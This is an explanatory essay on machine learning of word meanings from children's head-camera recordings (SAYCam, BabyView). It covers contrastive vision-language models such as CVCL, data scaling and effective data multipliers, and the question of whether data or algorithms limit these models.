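# Data or algorithms: what limits machines that learn language from a child's-eye view

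## The question, the recordings and the models

Grounded language learning means learning what words refer to by linking them to what one perceives, not only to other words. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that infants first link words to visible things at six to nine months of age, and that by 18 to 24 months children understand about 300 words on average, most of them nouns.

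Machines do much worse on similar material. Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with the speech around that child, and tested it on photographs of 64 kinds of everyday object. The network picked the right photograph out of four more than half the time for only 16 of the 64 kinds. CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, got 99.4% of the same trials right.

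One explanation is a shortage of data. Sixty-one hours is about 1% of the child's waking life over the period of the recordings, so a toddler who understands 300 words has had far more data to learn from than the network. The data also differ in kind from what usually trains such models. A head camera may film a table leg while a parent talks about lunch, whereas a caption on the internet tends to describe its picture. A third possible explanation is the learning algorithm. Children may have inductive biases, meaning anything built into a learner that makes it favour some conclusions before it has seen any data, such as an expectation that different words have different meanings. Psychologists were debating how much of this a child needs long before there were networks to train.

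The idea of building a machine that learns as a child does goes back at least to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) opens by quoting that proposal and turns the question of whether data or algorithms limit such machines into a contest. Entrants to the challenge, which opened in May 2026, must train a model only on one fixed set of child-view video. The organisers, most of them at Meta, ask whether changes to the architecture or algorithm alone can close the gap to web-trained models. They would take substantial progress as evidence that the main bottleneck is the algorithm rather than the scale of the data.

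Earlier, by contrast, Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) described neural networks as "data hungry" in *SAYCam*. They noted that a child's visual experience up to age two and a half is about a hundred times larger than the recordings they were publishing, and thought a similar increase in data would probably improve performance.

### Two collections of child-view video

Most of the work on this question uses one of two corpora. SAYCam follows three children, Sam in Australia and Alice and Asa in the United States, starting at six to eight months of age and ending at 24 to 31 months. The plan was to record twice a week, once at a fixed time and once at a random time, until the battery died or 90 minutes had passed. The children wore the camera on a headband, and a fisheye lens widened its view. When a child refused to wear it, the parents left it running nearby, so a little of the footage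 is not from the child's viewpoint.

Published figures for the length of SAYCam differ. Sullivan and colleagues give "more than 415 hours" in their introduction and "well over 500 hr" in their results. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) lists 221 hours for Sam, 141 for Alice and 137 for Asa, which comes to 499. The other corpus's creators count 476. For years, transcription was a more important limit than length. When SAYCam was published, people had transcribed 16.5% of the videos, so the 2024 model learned from only 61 of Sam's 221 hours. Vong and Lake later ran automatic speech recognition over the whole corpus and obtained about seven times as many utterances.

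The other corpus, BabyView, is an attempt to improve on SAYCam in nearly every respect. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, complain that SAYCam's video is low-resolution and often blurred, that every frame has a timestamp printed on it, and that the camera's limited vertical view cuts off the child's hands and anything they hold. SAYCam also covers only three children, all first-born and all with academic parents. BabyView uses a sports camera on a child's safety helmet, turned upright to capture a 100-degree vertical view, so an adult's face and a toy in the child's hand can appear in the same frame. Motion sensors in the camera record how the head moves.

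BabyView is still growing, so one has to check which release a result is based on. The first version of *The BabyView dataset* reported 493 hours, and the revised version reports 868 hours from 31 families, which corresponds to release 2025.1. Lin and colleagues, who made that release the fixed training set of their challenge, count 863 hours, and the BabyView project's website gives 894. For the next release, the website gives 1,428 hours, which *Baby Scale* (2026) rounds up to about 1,500. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,701 hours from 51 children for the 2026.1 release. Researchers in this area usually plot performance against the logarithm of the amount of data, so discrepancies of a few percent hardly matter here, but confusing 868 hours with 2,701 would.

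The project aims to collect 4,000 hours of recordings, roughly the time one child is awake in a year. The newest release holds about two thirds of that, spread over dozens of children. Among the 48 children whose recordings are mainly in English, the amount per child ranges from 0.2 to 192.1 hours.

Both corpora leave out much of what a child experiences. The camera follows the head, not the eyes, and does not record touch, taste or the effort of picking something up. BabyView families choose when to record, can withdraw any portion for six months afterwards, and do not film bath time. Most of the footage comes from inside the home. Frank and colleagues suspect that parents tend to switch the camera on when there is more talk than usual. The families are also not typical. In the 868-hour release, 24 of the 31 had at least one parent with a graduate degree, and seven were families of researchers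 in cognitive development.

The models discussed here receive speech as text, and transcription errors make it harder for them to learn. Long and colleagues checked the automatic transcripts of the 868-hour release against human ones and found about 35 errors for every 100 words spoken. For the youngest camera-wearers' own speech, there were more errors than words, because the software often transcribed babble as sentences. But text also makes the models' task easier because the words are already separated, while an infant has to find the word boundaries in a stream of sound.

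### How a contrastive model learns a word

A vision-language model is a neural network trained to relate images or video to text. Most of this research uses the simplest versions, which learn by contrast. Training makes the model's representations of an image and a piece of text more similar if the two occurred together and less similar if they did not.

The models train on frame-utterance pairs, each of which matches one video frame with the words spoken at about that moment. Frank and colleagues keep one frame per second and pair each utterance with the frame nearest its midpoint, which gives them 1,686,105 pairs from the English part of BabyView. Vong and Lake take up to 16 frames from the four seconds or so after an utterance begins, and draw one at random each time the utterance comes up in training. Neither procedure checks whether the frame is related to the words.

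A vision encoder then converts the frame in each pair into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a language encoder does the same for the utterance. The two embeddings have the same length (512 numbers in both of these studies), so they can be compared directly. The language encoder can be very simple. In the version that Frank and colleagues use, each word in the vocabulary has its own list of 512 adjustable numbers, and an utterance's embedding is the average of its words' lists, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have identical embeddings.

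The vision encoder is a much bigger network that has usually learned from images alone before any words are introduced. Researchers then freeze it and train only a thin layer on top. The images it learned from matter a great deal. A child-view encoder is trained only on head-camera video, while an off-the-shelf encoder has already been trained on internet images.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes the next step, the comparison, for a batch of *N* image-text pairs. The model computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text, which fills an *N* × *N* table with the true pairs on the diagonal and mismatches everywhere else. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

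Training adjusts the model to make the diagonal stand out. The quantity it reduces is the InfoNCE loss. Write *v<sub>i</sub>* for the embedding of frame *i* and *u<sub>i</sub>* for the embedding of its utterance, both scaled to length 1 so that their product is the cosine. In the direction from frames to utterances the loss is

$$L_{\text{frame}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

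The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right utterance among all the utterances in the batch. The temperature τ controls how sharply differences in similarity turn into differences in probability. A second term, *L*<sub>utterance</sub>, has the same form but uses the probability of the right frame given the utterance. The full loss is the average of the two terms.

A batch of three pairs is enough to see it work. Suppose the first frame shows a ball on a rug while someone says "look at the ball", the second shows a cup while someone says "here's your cup", and the third shows the kitchen floor while someone says "grandma's coming tomorrow". Partway through training, the similarities might be these:

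| | "look at the ball" | "here's your cup" | "grandma's coming tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ball on rug** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Cup** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Kitchen floor** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With τ = 0.1, dividing the ball row by τ gives 5, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. The true utterance gets 148.4 / 158.5, or 94% of the probability, so the loss for that row is −log 0.94, about 0.07. In the cup row, the true utterance gets 71%, for a loss of 0.35. In the kitchen floor row, "grandma's coming tomorrow" gets only 16%, for a loss of 1.86. The average over the rows is 0.76. The same calculation down the columns gives an average of 0.50, and the mean of the two is 0.63. A model that spread its probability evenly over the three candidates would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10, so this model does better than chance.

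Nearly four fifths of the remaining loss comes from the grandma pair, in which there is nothing to learn. The loss doesn't distinguish such a pair from an informative one, so this pair produces the strongest update, which nudges the embedding of "grandma" towards kitchen floors. The pair lacks referential alignment, meaning that its utterance doesn't refer to anything visible in the paired frame. In BabyView, the large majority of pairs resemble the grandma pair more than the ball pair.

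When the method works, it works through repetition. Somebody may mention grandma over a picture of a car seat one day and over a bookshelf the next, and the effects of these accidental pairings partly cancel, while "ball" keeps turning up with balls. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning, which means working out a word's meaning from what is present across the many occasions on which one hears it. Frank and colleagues treat the contrastive objective as a computational version of it, and the mathematics supports the comparison. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which named InfoNCE, shows that minimising the loss makes the model's score estimate a ratio, which here is the probability of a frame given the utterance divided by the probability of that frame in general. A floor that is in view all day therefore doesn't raise a frame's score for "ball",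 but a ball does if balls are in view more often when someone says the word than at other times.

### The four-choice test

Researchers mostly test which words a model has learned by adapting experiments on infants, in which a child hears a word and the experimenter notes which picture the child looks at. The machine version gives the model one word and four images, one from the right category and three from other categories drawn at random. The model's answer is the image whose embedding is most similar to the word's, and random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

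The images come from two main sources. Some sets use frames from the children's own recordings, labelled by category. The other common set shows single objects on a white background, and researchers call these the Konkle objects after the psychologist whose photographs they use. Vong and colleagues used 64 categories from it; the two later studies use 60. These photographs are harder for a child-view model because they look so different from the scenes in the children's recordings, but they are closer to what infants see in a laboratory.

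Guessing alone gives an expected score of 25% on this test, so a weak model can look better than it is. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the words perfectly and guesses at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Knowing half the words then gives 62.5%, and the 34.7% that the 2024 model scored overall on the Konkle objects corresponds to knowing about 13% of them. This is only a rough estimate because real models have partial knowledge of many words, but Frank and colleagues use the same assumption to convert parents' reports of their children's vocabularies into test scores. Some other tests offer two choices instead of four, so guessing alone gives an expected score of 50%.

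The test covers little besides concrete nouns, so a model could do well on it without learning what "give", "more" or "no" mean.

### What web-scale training consists of

The models that do well on such tests have learned from far larger collections. To train CLIP, Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, about 240 times as many as in the newest BabyView release. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and took at most 20,000 pairs for each, so that common subjects would not dominate the collection. CLIP also trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, compared with 256 in the BabyView experiments, so it had to pick out the right text for each image from many more wrong ones.

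Newer collections are much larger than CLIP's. Google's *WebLI* holds 10 billion pairs in 109 languages, according to *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026). *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SigLIP 2, a model that uses *WebLI*, was trained on more than 40 billion pairs. That figure presumably counts repeated passes over the same data.

DINOv3, the source of Frank and colleagues' off-the-shelf encoders, is a family of vision encoders from Meta that learn from images without captions. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, grouped them by visual similarity into a hierarchy of clusters, and sampled evenly across the clusters to get 1,689 million images. They then added some smaller sets. The whole 2026.1 release of BabyView, at one frame per second, has 9.7 million frames, about 170 times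 fewer than the Instagram sample. Many of those frames are also nearly identical to their neighbours, because a child who looks at the same thing for a minute produces sixty similar frames.

Both web collections were selected in ways that a child's surroundings are not. Instagram users chose what was worth photographing, and Meta's engineers then evened out the subjects. CLIP's dataset included only pairs whose text contained a listed word or phrase. So when CLIP beats a model trained on head-camera video, the two may share a loss function, but they differ in both the amount and the kind of data.

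## How to tell a shortage of data from a weakness of the algorithm

Comparing a child-view model with a toddler changes the learner as well as the data. To find out what holds the model back, researchers have to vary the amount of data, the kind of data and the algorithm one at a time, so it is useful to write the model's score on a test as a function of all three:

$$\text{score} = f(\text{amount},\ \text{kind},\ \text{algorithm})$$

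The amount of data is the number of frame-utterance pairs. The kind of data covers referential alignment, the clutter in a typical frame and the variety of scenes. The algorithm covers the objective (the quantity that training reduces), the network architecture and any inductive biases its designers build in.

If the amount of data is the limit, giving the same method more footage of the same sort should raise its score steadily, and the trend should reach a child's level at an amount of footage that a child could have experienced. If the kind of data is the limit, more footage should help little, but replacing the pairs with an equal number of better-matched or less cluttered ones should help a lot. If the algorithm is the limit, a different method should do much better on the same pairs.

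In practice, the algorithm, the amount of data and the kind of data are hard to change one at a time. Replacing a child-view encoder with an off-the-shelf one looks like a change of algorithm, but it also adds data, because the new encoder was trained on 1.7 billion internet images. Keeping only the pairs in which the words match the scene improves the kind of data but reduces the amount. Recording more families increases both the amount of footage and its variety.

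The limit can also change as the data grow. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained translation networks on between 500,000 and 512 million pairs of sentences ("NMT" is neural machine translation) and found that the loss, a measure of error, followed

$$L(D) = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{D} + C\right)^{p}$$

where *D* is the number of sentence pairs, *C* is a constant that shrinks as the network gets bigger, and *p* is about a quarter. While 1/*D* is much larger than *C*, a bigger network barely helps, and doubling the data cuts the loss by about 16%. Once 1/*D* is much smaller than *C*, the loss sits near α*C<sup>p</sup>* and most of the remaining improvement has to come from a bigger network. So the same model can be short of data at one size of dataset and short of capacity at another.

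Computing power can also limit a model. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) separates training runs that are short of computation from those that are short of data or model size. Researchers seldom discuss this for child-view models, though perhaps they should. Frank and colleagues trained their child-view encoders on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the two smaller encoders made only about ten passes over the frames. A shortage of computation could explain some of the weakness of such encoders.

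### Measuring a better method in hours of footage

A gain of five points on a test is hard to compare with a thousand extra hours of video. The effective data multiplier puts both in the same units. If method B trained on *N* examples does as well as method A would on *mN* examples of the same kind, then *m* is the multiplier of B over A:

$$\text{score}_B(N) = \text{score}_A(mN)$$

With *m* = 10, one hour of footage is worth ten.

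The multiplier can be constant, or it can change with *N*, and this makes a large difference to what one may conclude. An invented example shows why. Frank and colleagues fit four-choice accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy}(N) = 25 + \frac{U - 25}{1 + \exp\left(-(\log_{10} N - \mu)/s\right)}$$

Here 25 is the score from guessing, *U* is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited data, μ is the point where the score is halfway from guessing to the ceiling, and *s* sets how gradual the climb is. For example, an old method might have a ceiling of 60%, a halfway point at one million pairs (μ = 6) and *s* = 0.5. One improvement might move the halfway point to 100,000 pairs and leave the ceiling at 60%. An alternative might raise the ceiling to 90% and leave the halfway point at one million pairs.

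| Training pairs | Old method | Earlier halfway point | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 29.2% | 42.5% | 32.7% |
| **1 million** | 42.5% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| **10 million** | 55.8% | 59.4% | 82.3% |
| **100 million** | 59.4% | 59.9% | 88.8% |

The improvements look about equally good when tested only at one million pairs. But moving the halfway point only shifts the curve to the left. Its multiplier is 10 everywhere, so a laboratory that could collect ten times as much video could match any score of the improved method with the old one.

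If an improvement raises the ceiling instead, the multiplier grows with the amount of data. It is a little over 2 at 100,000 pairs and about 19 at one million. At ten million there is no multiplier, because the improved method scores 82.3% and the old one never gets past 60%. This result would show that more data alone could never be enough for the old method. A plateau in the old method's own curve wouldn't show this, because ambiguous test pictures or uninformative pairs might hold every method down to 60%. The improved method's score on the same data rules out that explanation.

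A shortage of data and a weakness of the algorithm are hardest to tell apart when data are scarce. Far below the halfway point, the formula is close to 25 + (*U* − 25) exp((log<sub>10</sub> *N* − μ)/*s*). Raising the ceiling *U* then has the same effect as lowering the halfway point μ, so even a careful fit cannot separate them without enough training data for the curve to start levelling off.

Most of the evidence on how real improvements behave comes from text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a language model could get from 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no limit on computation. They penalised large weights up to about 30 times more strongly than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. The standard recipe would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match the best group of five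 networks that they trained, and 5.17 times as much to match the level they extrapolated for unlimited computation. They fitted the loss of each recipe with

$$L(D) = \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}} + E$$

where *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. If two recipes share the same α and *E*, setting their losses equal gives

$$m = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

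which doesn't depend on *D*. The fitted values of α were all 0.23 or 0.24 and those of *E* lay between 1.89 and 1.96, so as far as Kim and colleagues could tell, their improvements shifted the curve and left its limit where it was. With α that small, cutting *A* by a third is worth about five times the data. They warn that the fits are noisy, since each rests on four quantities of text.

A multiplier can also shrink as the amount of data grows. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "effective data multiplier" and studied language models trained first on ordinary text and then on Python code. For one small model given 300,000 characters of Python, the earlier training had the same effect as increasing the amount of Python about 1,000-fold. Each tenfold increase in Python divided the multiplier by about 6.6, and with very large amounts the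 smallest models did worse than if they had been trained on Python alone.

Researchers can apply the same measure to the kind of data. Frank and colleagues estimate how many times more unfiltered pairs a model needs to match one trained on pairs in which the words refer to something visible. It is less clear whether poor data multiplies the amount needed by a fixed factor. In translation, Bansal and colleagues found that noisier text or a somewhat worse architecture hardly changed the exponent *p*, so a constant factor of extra data made up for either. The exception was text that another program had translated, which could make the exponent much worse. By contrast, *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) reports that switching datasets or adding noise strongly affected the exponent. When exponents differ, the factor of extra data needed grows without limit as the target gets harder. So if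 a head camera's loosely matched speech requires ten times the footage at one level of performance, researchers can't assume that it does at every level.

### What a good entry in the EgoBabyVLM contest would prove

Lin and colleagues will treat two results together as evidence that the algorithm is the main bottleneck. Models trained only on BabyView must "close a meaningful fraction" of the gap to web-trained models on Machine-DevBench, a two-choice test of words and sentences. Their vision and language encoders must also be no worse than encoders trained separately on the same recordings.

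They don't say what fraction of the gap would be meaningful, and the size of the gap depends on which web-trained model is used for comparison. Their best BabyView baseline scores 53.6%, where guessing gives 50%. CLIP scores 78.8%, and LLaVA, which joins a vision encoder to a large language model, scores 93.4%. An entry that scored 66% would close about half of the gap to CLIP but less than a third of the gap to LLaVA.

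If nobody succeeds in a contest, we learn little about whether the data or the algorithms are the limit. The recordings may be too few or too poor, or the right method may exist but nobody has entered it. A contest tests only the algorithms that people happened to try, with the time and computers they had.

A strong entry would show that 863 hours of this video contain much more usable information than the baselines extract. That would count heavily against the view that data of this kind are too poor for any method. It would not show that the baseline method couldn't do as well with more footage. Every entrant trains on the same release, and a comparison at one quantity of data can't distinguish a method that needs less data to reach the same performance from one that can reach a level the baseline never would. If the winner's multiplier over the baseline were only three, the baseline could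 match it by training on the 2,701-hour release, which is about three times as large.

The organisers could easily fix much of this by training the winning method and the baseline on a tenth of the corpus, a third of it, all of it, and the newer release, then publishing both curves. They could also set a target score in advance.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data and the match between words and images drive learning more than architecture or scale alone. Yet on the contest's home page, *EgoBabyVLM Challenge* (2026), they predict that beating the baselines will probably take new objectives, architectures or curricula, "not new data". The two statements fit together only if we also assume that infants learn well without the well-matched pairs that current methods depend on, and so a better method must be possible.

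### The argument from children

The argument is that children learn words from experience like that in the recordings, while models trained on the recordings learn few, so the data must be sufficient and the fault must lie in how the models learn.

Frank and colleagues count 697 utterances an hour in BabyView. At that rate, with 4,000 waking hours a year, a child would have heard perhaps 4.2 million utterances by 18 months, roughly a hundredth of the number of captions in CLIP's training set. So at least one kind of learner doesn't need data on the scale of the web.

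The 863 hours in the contest amount to about two and a half months of waking life, whereas infants first link words to things at six to nine months, after some 2,000 to 3,000 hours. A model that learned no words from 863 hours would be level with a three-month-old. The comparison isn't exact, because BabyView films older children, whose surroundings are probably richer in toys and in talk about them than a newborn's. Even so, the child's success is evidence of what can be learned from several thousand hours, and tells us little about what can be learned from several hundred.

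The child also doesn't start from nothing. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and colts walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig the burrows of their biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when first shown them. Zador adds that no learning algorithm can be good at everything, so each must favour some kinds of solution over others. If children have evolved to favour the right kinds, they could learn quickly with an unremarkable algorithm.

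This inheritance can be counted as either data or algorithm. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns from its surroundings during its life. In the outer loop, evolution adjusts the learner's starting state according to how well whole lives turn out, so an entire life is a single data point. On this picture, evolved structure comes from an enormous amount of past data, but it is also part of the learning machinery a newborn starts with.

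Whether the inheritance counts as data or as algorithm determines what a fair comparison would be. If it counts as data, a child resembles a network that has already had a great deal of training, and an off-the-shelf encoder might be a reasonable stand-in for what evolution supplies. Frank and colleagues allow for this when they say that good visual representations could be learned or partly inherited. If it counts as algorithm, the comparison should start from an untrained network with better built-in structure. Zador gives a reason to count it as algorithm. The genome is far too small to list the connections in a brain, so it must pass on compressed rules for wiring one up, a constraint he calls the genomic bottleneck. Engineers might be able to write compact rules into a program, but the 304 million weights of Frank and colleagues' largest off-the-shelf encoder are not compact in that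 sense.

A head camera also misses some of the information a child learns from. A child who hears "heavy" while lifting a pan feels its weight, which no frame records. Dupoux and colleagues point out that systems that learn only by observing struggle to tell causes from correlations, and Vong and Lake say future models should include learning from action and social interaction. Lin and colleagues think current models lack, among other mechanisms, the use of gaze and pointing and the linking of words to actions and their effects. They present these as advances in method, but a head camera captures such signals only in part, so new data might be necessary too.

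Children also choose their own data. A toddler who is puzzled by a toy can pick it up, turn it over and look at a parent until the parent names it. Dupoux and colleagues note that models which learn by observation have no built-in way to select what they see next. The recordings keep some of the benefit of the child's choices, since the head-mounted camera films what the child chose to look at. However, those choices suited what that child knew at that moment, and a model that misidentifies cups can't seek out more views of them.

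Children learn language from their experience, so that experience is enough for a learner with a human starting state, a body and some control over what happens next. We don't yet know whether the filmed part of it is enough for a program that has none of these.

### Where the researchers stand

Vong and Lake conclude that a generic learner can pick up many words from the kind and quantity of information in children's surroundings, "without the need for additional linguistic inductive biases". In their experiments, which child's recordings a model learned from mattered more than which language encoder it used. Lake told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting". Emin Orhan, who worked with both on the 2024 study, published a companion paper with Lake that year on learning to see from a child's perspective "without strong inductive biases". If they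 are right, changing the architecture should give multipliers close to 1. But their claim is about what can be learned, and a plain network's success in learning many words from a child's recordings doesn't show that it would learn a toddler's vocabulary from a toddler's experience.

Emmanuel Dupoux, who co-wrote both the contest paper and the essay with LeCun and Malik, puts more blame on the algorithm. He and his colleagues argue that more training data alone cannot fix models' failures in unfamiliar settings, because real life keeps changing and always contains new cases. They also observe that human engineers do much of the work attributed to machine learning, by selecting the data, ordering the training and adjusting the objective. Researchers who hold this view would presumably predict large multipliers for new methods, and perhaps higher ceilings.

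Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, take a position between pure learning and inborn knowledge. They hold that scale is enough when data are abundant, and that built-in structure is the right design when data are limited. If so, the multiplier from structure should be large at a few hundred hours and shrink as the hours increase, as the multiplier from earlier training did for Python. They distinguish innate learning machinery, such as an architecture and an objective, from innate content, such as a concept of an object. Their model has only the machinery, and it learned from BabyView video to judge depth, follow motion and pick out objects, though not to name anything. Daniel Yamins is the senior author, and Michael Frank, who led the scaling study, is an author of both this paper and the contest paper, so the three papers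 do not come from rival schools.

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, argues in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023) that people have six early-emerging systems of core knowledge, each specific to its own domain. She draws on research on infants, children, adults and animals. Aw and colleagues regard their results as a challenge to strong versions of this view. The results weaken the argument that a child's visual experience is too noisy for a learner to acquire such abilities without inborn concepts. But a network's success without inborn concepts doesn't prove that infants lack them, and infants might still need them to learn as early as they do.

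## What models have learned from the recordings of single children

Vong and colleagues built CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), the network they trained on Sam's recordings, to test whether children need special abilities to learn words. In many theories of word learning, infants have strong inductive biases, specialised language machinery or an early ability to work out what a speaker means, partly because psychologists assumed that learning words would be too hard otherwise. Researchers can't remove these abilities from an infant to see how much it still learns, but they can train a program that lacks them on a child's recordings. If the program learns a word, then learning that word doesn't require those abilities.

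CVCL is therefore a deliberately simple contrastive model. Its language encoder just averages the words in an utterance, and its frozen vision encoder had learned from Sam's video alone. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) describes a training set of 600,000 frames paired with 37,500 utterances, all spoken to Sam by other people. The utterances contain about 225,000 words, which Vong and colleagues estimate to be 0.8% to 2.2% of the speech Sam heard over those 19 months. The network had one advantage over Sam, since it could go through the same material up to 400 times.

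### The test on Sam's own surroundings

The main test, Labeled-S, is multiple-choice, with four options per trial and frames from Sam's footage. It has 100 trials for each of 22 categories, including "ball", "crib", "sand", "hand", "floor" and "kitchen". The frames come from a pool of about 58,000 hand-labelled frames, according to *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023). These are favourable words to test, because Sam often saw the things and also heard their names.

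CVCL picked the right frame 61.6% of the time. A model would get about the same score if it were always right on about half of the 22 words and chose at random on the rest. Vong and colleagues ran the same test on two damaged versions of the model and on two models with better training data. They also repeated all of these tests with the Konkle photographs of single objects.

| Model | 22 categories, Sam's footage | 64 categories, photographs |
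|---|---|---|
| **CVCL** | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| **Shuffled pairs** | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| **Random visual features** | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| **CLIP** | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| **Linear probe** | 81.6% | 90.7% |

For the shuffled version, they paired each utterance with a frame from some other moment. The model still received every picture and every word, but it scored about as well as guessing, so CVCL's success depended on what Sam was seeing while people spoke. In the other damaged version, the vision encoder was left untrained, with its random starting values. This model still partly learned "sand" and "car", perhaps because colour and texture help a lot in recognising those two.

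The linear probe is a simple classifier on top of the same frozen vision encoder, trained on hand-made labels instead of speech. It scored 81.6% with all the labels and 65.9% with 1% of them, which was still a little better than CVCL. By comparing how often each model met a category's name, Vong and colleagues estimated that one labelled frame is worth at least seven examples from natural speech. This estimate is an effective data multiplier for the kind of data, measured at a single level of performance. They call the estimate conservative, presumably because the probe was already ahead of CVCL at that ratio.

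They also concluded that a model can acquire many early words from as few as ten to a hundred natural examples. This is less efficient than it sounds, because each example is an utterance paired with an average of 16 video frames, and the network could return to it hundreds of times. The vision encoder had also learned from Sam's video before the model was given any words.

### Why CLIP scores only 66.7%

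On this test, CVCL is only about five points behind CLIP, and it came within 5% of CLIP's score on 11 of the 22 categories. Web-scale data still make a large difference on the photographs, where the same two models are 65 points apart.

The likelier explanation is that the 22-category test is hard even for a model that has learned the words, because its categories overlap. The list includes both "floor" and "ground", both "room" and "kitchen", and "toy" alongside "ball" and "puzzle". In a trial for "floor", one of the wrong frames may come from the kitchen category and show plenty of floor. Vong and Lake point out that CLIP does badly on "floor" and "hand", and it is hard to believe that CLIP can't recognize a hand.

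The linear probe shows that a higher score is possible. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled frames, from which it could learn which of several visible things the labellers tended to name. CLIP and CVCL had no labelled frames. A score in the high sixties may be roughly the best a model can do by knowing the words alone. If so, CVCL has little room to improve on this test, however much better it gets at learning words, and a small gap between its score and CLIP's is almost no guide to how far apart the two models are in ability.

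Vong and colleagues were aware of the overlap and also made a version with 15 mutually exclusive categories. Later attempts to improve CVCL, such as *Objects Before Words* (2026), use a 15-category version for their comparisons.

### Unfamiliar photographs

CVCL has far more room to improve on the Konkle photographs, since CLIP gets nearly all of them right. CVCL did better than guessing on 58 of the 64 categories, though usually not by much.

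Part of the problem is that the 64 words include many that Sam rarely heard. "Ball" occurs in 481 training examples, but "desk", "fan", "kayak", "crib", "pizza" and "tricycle" occur in only three each. Vong and colleagues also show how accuracy varied between pictures of the same thing for "butterfly", "bucket", "button" and "spoon". For three of these words, CVCL never chose one of the photographs when it was the right answer, but chose another between 60% and 87% of the time. It seems to have linked each word to only some of the ways the object can look.

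On the photographs, the probe reached 90.7%. It learned from labelled photographs of the same sort, but the vision encoder beneath it had been trained only on images of Sam's surroundings, so the encoder could already tell most of these objects apart. For these words at least, CVCL's weakness therefore lay more in linking each word to the right region of the encoder's visual space than in distinguishing the objects. Either the word came up too rarely, or what the model had learned in a cluttered room didn't carry over to an object on a white background.

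### The same experiment with three children

When the first study came out, only Sam's recordings had transcripts, so nobody could check whether its result depended on Sam. Vong and Lake released a first account of their replication in July 2025 and published it in August 2026. Their automatic transcripts let them use the recordings of all three SAYCam children. They also replaced CVCL's convolutional vision encoder with a vision transformer, a more recent design, again trained only on the child's own video.

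They began with Sam and the original 22-category test. Every score from automatic transcripts is an average over three training runs.

| Training material from Sam | Training utterances | Includes videos that supplied test frames | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human transcripts (2024 model)** | about 37,500 | Yes | 61.6% |
| **Automatic, same videos** | 39,649 | Yes | 56.9% |
| **Automatic, other videos only** | 91,953 | No | 57.1% |
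| **Automatic, all videos** | 122,571 | Yes | 63.2% |

Training on automatic transcripts of the same videos lowered the score by nearly five points, although the change of vision encoder may account for some of the difference. Vong and Lake were not surprised that the drop was so small, because the test covers only common nouns, which can be learned despite a fair number of transcription errors, and what a child sees changes slowly enough that an utterance can be mistimed by a few seconds and still be paired with the right scene. They did not try to separate speakers, so this training set also contains any of Sam's own speech that the software transcribed, accurately or not.

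In the 2024 study, the training and test frames were different selections from the same videos, so CVCL might have recognised particular scenes instead of learning what balls look like. A model that was never trained on those videos paired with speech scored 57.1%, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. This check is weaker than it looks, however, because the model had more than twice as many utterances as the one that scored 56.9%, and the extra data may have made up for a real loss from moving to new videos. The vision encoder may also have seen the test videos during its training without words.

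Training on all of Sam's videos, about 3.5 times as much data as the original CVCL had, raised the score from 61.6% to 63.2%. Vong and Lake call this gain "relatively minimal". They suggest that the new videos contain more of the same scenes and talk, or that the test is too noisy for any model to do much better. CLIP's score of 66.7% supports the second explanation.

But the 61.6% came from human transcripts, so it is the wrong baseline for judging the effect of more data. Compared with the result from automatic transcripts of the original videos, the gain is considerably larger, at 6.3 points for about three times as many utterances. Even this gain is hard to attribute to the amount of data. Accuracy did not improve when the training set went from 39,649 utterances to 91,953 from other videos. It rose six points when the set grew by another third and again included the videos that supplied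 the test frames. Familiar rooms may have helped as much as the extra hours did. Three training sets that differ in both size and familiarity can't establish a trend, and Frank and colleagues have since varied the amount of data much more carefully, with up to 2,441 hours of BabyView.

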